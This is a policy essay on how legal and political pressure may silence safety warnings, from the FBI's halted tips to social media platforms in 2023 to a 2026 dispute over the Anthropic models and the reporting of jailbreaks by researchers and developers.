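An agency's staff may be afraid to use even a carefully designed channel for warnings. A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful speech or cooperation because they fear legal or political trouble. In AI safety, it could silence officials who know of a danger, developers who find a weakness in their own models, or outside researchers who discover a jailbreak. The effect is hard to prove because an unsent warning usually leaves no record, and people often have other reasons for keeping quiet.

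### The months without warnings

The best evidence of how legal uncertainty affects officials comes from their dealings with social media companies. On July 4, 2023, Judge Terry Doughty issued a preliminary injunction in *Missouri v. Biden* against several agencies and dozens of named officials. The order barred them from "urging, encouraging, pressuring, or inducing in any manner" the removal of protected speech. It also listed eight things they could still do, including warning companies about national security threats, foreign attempts to influence elections and malicious cyber activity.

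Many officials stopped sending those warnings anyway. The day after the order, the State Department canceled its regular meeting with Facebook, which was supposed to cover hacking threats and preparations for the 2024 election, according to Stars and Stripes (2023). A spokesperson told Gizmodo that the department had postponed the meeting while it reviewed the order. The Sun Journal reported late that year that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had received no federal notices about foreign influence campaigns since July. Pinterest said agencies had also stopped contacting it about political disinformation.

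The FBI suspended its quarterly meetings with the platforms. In October its director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau still had some contact with the platforms but had changed all of it "out of an abundance of caution." Homeland Security Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas said his department had stopped participating in its periodic meetings with the companies.

Officials stopped doing even things the judge had expressly allowed. The order defined "protected free speech" only by pointing to First Amendment case law, so an FBI agent had to work out for herself which messages were safe. She could tell Facebook that Russian operatives ran a certain account. If she also told it to watch for the account's slogans, and Americans were repeating them, she might have violated the ban on "be on the lookout" notices. The order named two FBI employees personally. An agent risked a contempt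 hearing if she sent the wrong email, but would probably face no consequences for sending nothing. Evelyn Douek told the Sun Journal that without clear guidance, officials tend to "err on the side of caution and just not do anything."

The Supreme Court suspended the injunction in October 2023, but according to The New York Times' *FBI resumes flagging foreign disinformation to social media giants* (2024), the bureau did not resume its warnings to platforms until February 2024, about seven months after it had stopped. The regular meetings took longer to resume. In July 2024, after the Supreme Court had thrown out the injunction, the Justice Department said they would restart within weeks.

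The FBI resumed sharing information with social media companies in February 2024. Techdirt's *The Murthy Arguments Went So Poorly For The States* (2024) credited a Supreme Court hearing that had gone badly for Missouri and Louisiana, but that hearing didn't take place until March. A likelier reason is that the Justice Department had just written procedures telling agents what they could send.

Congress may also have frightened officials. Representative Jim Jordan's House Judiciary Committee was investigating contacts between agencies and platforms and subpoenaed the FBI in August 2023. When the meetings seemed to be resuming, the committee wrote to the bureau that this was "deeply troubling" (House Judiciary Committee, 2024). Congressional pressure may help explain why the silence continued after October, but it can't easily explain why the State Department canceled a meeting within a day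 of the injunction. The FBI also kept sharing tips after the committee's 2024 letter, so political anger alone did not stop the sharing once agents had rules to follow.

The pause in government tips did some harm, though nobody knows how much. Before the 2020 election, Meta removed covert operations based in Russia, Mexico and Iran after tips from law enforcement about what the operators were doing elsewhere. In the summer of 2024, after the tips had resumed, X closed 968 accounts that the Justice Department had linked to Russian intelligence and state television, and Meta removed another network because of an FBI tip. These cases are good evidence that warnings help companies find fake accounts, but they don't show how many voters the accounts influenced. Meta also found 4,789 fake American accounts during the pause, so companies could still find some fake accounts without the government's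 help.

An official who wants to warn an AI developer should be less nervous than the FBI agents of 2023, because she isn't under an injunction as they were. But she lacks the written list of permitted warnings that a judge gave them, and judges have not decided whether a model's answers are speech. If the agents hesitated over foreign propaganda even with that list, she might reasonably ask a lawyer before contacting a developer about a jailbreak.

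### Silence as a policy

In December 2024, Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee extended the complaint about social media to AI. Their report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, treated the Biden administration's work on AI safety as an attempt to control what models say. This concern is fair when applied to government efforts against "misinformation," because an official who decides which answers are misinformation can easily start policing opinions. It is much weaker when applied to tests of whether a model can attack a hospital. The report's broad criticism may have left government testers unsure which parts of their work a later Congress would call censorship. Nobody has shown that the report stopped a particular warning, and the government continued to test models.

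A month later, President Trump signed the executive order *Restoring Freedom of Speech and Ending Federal Censorship* (2025). It barred federal employees from engaging in or facilitating conduct that would unconstitutionally abridge a citizen's speech. The Constitution already prohibited most of this, so the order changed little about what officials could lawfully say. But it also directed the attorney general to investigate the previous four years of federal activity and recommend "remedial actions." An agent who had sent a lawful tip in 2022 might now have to explain it to investigators. Unlike Doughty's injunction, the order did not describe any warnings that officials could safely send.

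In February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. According to Lawfare, the task force occasionally gave platforms information they could choose to use. Bondi wanted to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and end "risks of further weaponization," according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public (2025). CBS News reported that the cybersecurity agency CISA fired or suspended at least a dozen people who worked on foreign interference, and that its acting director ordered a review of every job connected with election security.

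These employees fell silent because their superiors had decided to end the work, not because they were unsure about the law. Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, CNN reported that federal channels for warning election officials about foreign threats were at their weakest since 2016. The report, quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), drew on interviews with nearly a dozen election security experts and attributed the decline to cuts in federal programs. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also found that cooperation with states and industry had weakened.

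Legal uncertainty therefore explains much of the silence in 2023 but little of it in 2026. Clearer rules would have helped FBI agents who were afraid to send emails, but they can't replace the staff whom agencies have since fired. Legal uncertainty and the firings aren't entirely separate causes, since Bondi's talk of "weaponization" echoed the accusations in the lawsuit. CISA also still has a legal reason to be careful, because Louisiana can enforce the March 2026 consent decree against it, as the state's Attorney General stressed when announcing the settlement.

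### What the Pentagon case shows about developers

A developer might stop criticizing the government for fear of losing contracts, or stop reporting weaknesses for fear that officials will restrict its models. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon provides evidence mainly about criticism.

In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), Judge Lin cited several signs of a chilling effect. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic "expressing deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about the company and the consequences of associating with it, and some investors had similar concerns. Trade associations for government contractors told her that clients had ended contracts and frozen partnerships, and that their members feared the same treatment without prior "findings or process." In another brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions would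 "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understood the technology's dangers.

The customers' inquiries are good evidence of commercial damage but weak evidence that anyone stopped talking about safety. Hegseth had publicly told military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic, so a contractor that used Claude had to ask whether it was breaking the rules. It would have asked the same question whatever his reason for the ban. The trade associations came closer to describing a chilling effect, because their members feared that officials might do the same to them.

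The 38 employees know a lot about how AI companies discuss risk, but they were predicting what their colleagues would do, and they had themselves just criticized the government in a public court filing. Lin could still find retaliation, because the legal test doesn't require proof that anyone kept quiet.

Some cooperation certainly stopped, but because of orders rather than fear. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's AI. Anthropic received stop-work orders.

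Anthropic's behavior is evidence against a strong chill. On April 7, less than two weeks after Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions, it announced a program to use its Mythos model for defensive security work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and it later gave government partners access. Officials had punished Anthropic more severely than any other developer, yet it was still telling them about its most dangerous model. But Anthropic had won an injunction, and it has built much of its reputation on safety. A small company that depends on one federal contract might have said less.

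### Whether the June shutdown discourages disclosure

The Fable 5 shutdown gave developers a more direct reason to hide weaknesses. Amazon found a jailbreak and mentioned it to the White House, and within about a day Anthropic had lost its two newest models. Another developer might respond by giving fewer outsiders early access, making testers sign stricter confidentiality agreements, or even avoiding tests for abilities it would then have to explain to officials. Security experts quoted in Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* feared that companies would remove abilities that defenders use to find and fix flaws. Removing them would leave the developer with less to report, but it would also make the model less useful to a hospital trying to protect itself.

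Hiding a weakness is risky, however, when competitors can find it within days, as Amazon did. A sensible developer could decide to report the weakness to the government, with its own test results and a proposed filter, before a competitor describes it less favorably.

The largest companies seem to have drawn that conclusion. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while officials reviewed GPT-5.6. From the summer onward, OpenAI and Anthropic also told the NSA how quickly their models were advancing in cryptography, although they had just seen how officials could act on alarming news. Developers' voluntary testing agreements with CAISI continued. Defense One reported that the NSA's deputy director said on a conference panel that the companies building the most advanced models were involved in many conversations with the agency.

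That is fairly strong evidence that the shutdown did not stop major developers from talking to the government. It doesn't prove that they talked willingly, because fear can also make a company share more. Anthropic promised to report malicious activity in the settlement that put its models back online. A frightened developer might tell officials everything they want to know while publishing less about its models' weaknesses, leaving outside researchers and customers less informed than before. Someone who counted meetings between developers and agencies would mistake this for better cooperation.

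### Researchers who find the flaws

A researcher who reports a jailbreak normally expects the developer to fix it. After June, she might worry that officials would respond by taking the model away from everyone, including colleagues who use it to protect computers. She might also worry about what officials would say about her.

Katie Moussouris helped the Defense Department create its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. After she reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic, the administration portrayed her as a "radical Democrat," according to Axios. The attack did not silence Moussouris, who responded with a detailed blog post, but the next expert could understandably refuse such a job.

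Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions on Fable and Mythos, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. Stamos told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." Moussouris argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. She was at least partly right, because Anthropic's new filter blocks more harmless coding requests than the old one.

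The letter shows that many experts were alarmed, but its signers were not too frightened to criticize the president's decision publicly. Nearly all the signers named in news reports are established figures. A graduate student on a visa, or an engineer whose employer sells software to the Pentagon, would have much more to lose and might never sign such a letter. We therefore can't tell from the letter whether less secure researchers have stopped reporting jailbreaks.

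If reports did fall after June, fear would be only one possible explanation. Anthropic might also have made its safeguards harder to bypass, and for 18 days nobody outside the company could test Fable.

The shutdown also temporarily cut off parts of the NSA from Mythos 5, Defense One reported. The agency had been using Mythos models to test the defenses of American military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The loss of access was a direct result of the order rather than a chilling effect, since nobody at the NSA gave up the model out of fear. The agency had reportedly wanted emergency controls itself.

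### Too much caution and too much freedom

Both strict and loose limits on officials could cause harm, and both harms should count. Strict limits could leave a hospital exposed because no official dared to call the developer, while loose limits could let officials decide what a model tells its users about the president.

In *Rosado v. Bondi*, Judge Jorge Alonso found in April 2026 that two former senior Trump administration officials had probably coerced Facebook into removing a group called "ICE Sightings—Chicagoland" and Apple into dropping an app called Eyes Up. Users of both shared information about immigration enforcement (Calvert, 2026, *Will the First Amendment Affect the Midterms?*). The same kind of pressure on an AI developer would be much harder to notice, because the result could be a blander answer about immigration raids rather than the removal of a group or app.

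The public is worried about this sort of pressure. In an April poll of 1,000 Americans for FIRE, 75% were at least somewhat concerned about the federal government pushing social media companies to suppress certain viewpoints, and 77% worried about officials pressing technology companies for unrestricted access to their products for mass surveillance. These figures don't measure how often officials apply such pressure. The questions Calvert reports are also only about officials doing too much. If asked, people might have been just as concerned about an agency that knew of an attack on hospitals and warned nobody.

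Judges can restrain officials without frightening all of them by writing narrow injunctions. Alonso's injunction forbids the government from pressuring two companies about one group and one app. An FBI agent with a tip about ransomware can easily see that it doesn't apply to her. Doughty's injunction covered 21 named services and "like companies," and it barred encouragement as well as threats. Its breadth probably did more to silence officials than any rule against coercion would have. But a narrow order protects only the people who sued, so the next app developer has to file a new lawsuit.

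The balance also depends on what officials want to discuss. People could die if an agency is too cautious to warn a developer that its model writes working attack code, and a filter for that code would block little protected speech. The public loses almost nothing if caution keeps an agency from raising a chatbot's political opinions, because anyone who dislikes those opinions can argue with them. FIRE accepts that many contacts between agencies and platforms are constitutional but wants them to be transparent, which would help outsiders see which subjects officials raise.

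### How to tell fear from other causes

Companies and senior officials have confirmed that federal warnings stopped in 2023, and the timing links much of that silence to the injunction. There is no comparable evidence about developers or researchers. The record in Judge Lin's case documents lost business and widespread anxiety, but the claims that people will disclose fewer dangers are still predictions.

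Better data could test them. The table describes what each explanation would lead one to expect.

| Who may be silent | Pattern that would suggest legal or political fear | Pattern that would suggest another cause | Records needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | Warnings about influence campaigns fall while warnings about ransomware hold steady | Both fall together after staff cuts | Monthly counts by agency and subject, including drafts that officials never sent |
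| Developers | Voluntary reports fall most at companies that need federal contracts or licenses | Reports fall equally everywhere as safeguards improve | The dates on which each company found a weakness and told CAISI |
| Researchers | Reports about American models fall, or more of them arrive anonymously, while reports about foreign models do not change | Reports fall for all models, and jailbreaks succeed less often in independent tests | Developers' logs of incoming reports and an anonymous survey |

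Comparing warnings on different subjects can help show whether legal fear or budget cuts reduced contact between agencies and companies. Warnings about ransomware raise far fewer free speech questions than warnings about political propaganda, so a lawyer worried about legal risk would treat them differently, while a budget cut might end both. Wray's remark that the FBI kept some contact with platforms in 2023 fits the legal fear explanation, though he gave no numbers.

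California's SB 53 offers a partial way to check whether fear is making developers report less to the federal government. The law requires companies to report certain serious incidents to the state, so those reports could serve as a baseline. If reports to the state held steady while voluntary reports to the federal government fell, fear of federal officials would be a more plausible explanation than safer models. The comparison would be rough, because the law covers only the most serious incidents and a company can break it by failing to report.

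The logs required by the JAWBONE Act could supply some of the missing data about officials, but they would record only the messages that officials sent. To find unsent messages, an inspector general would have to ask agency lawyers which warnings they had stopped or delayed, and why. This modest project could begin with the FBI's drafts from the second half of 2023.
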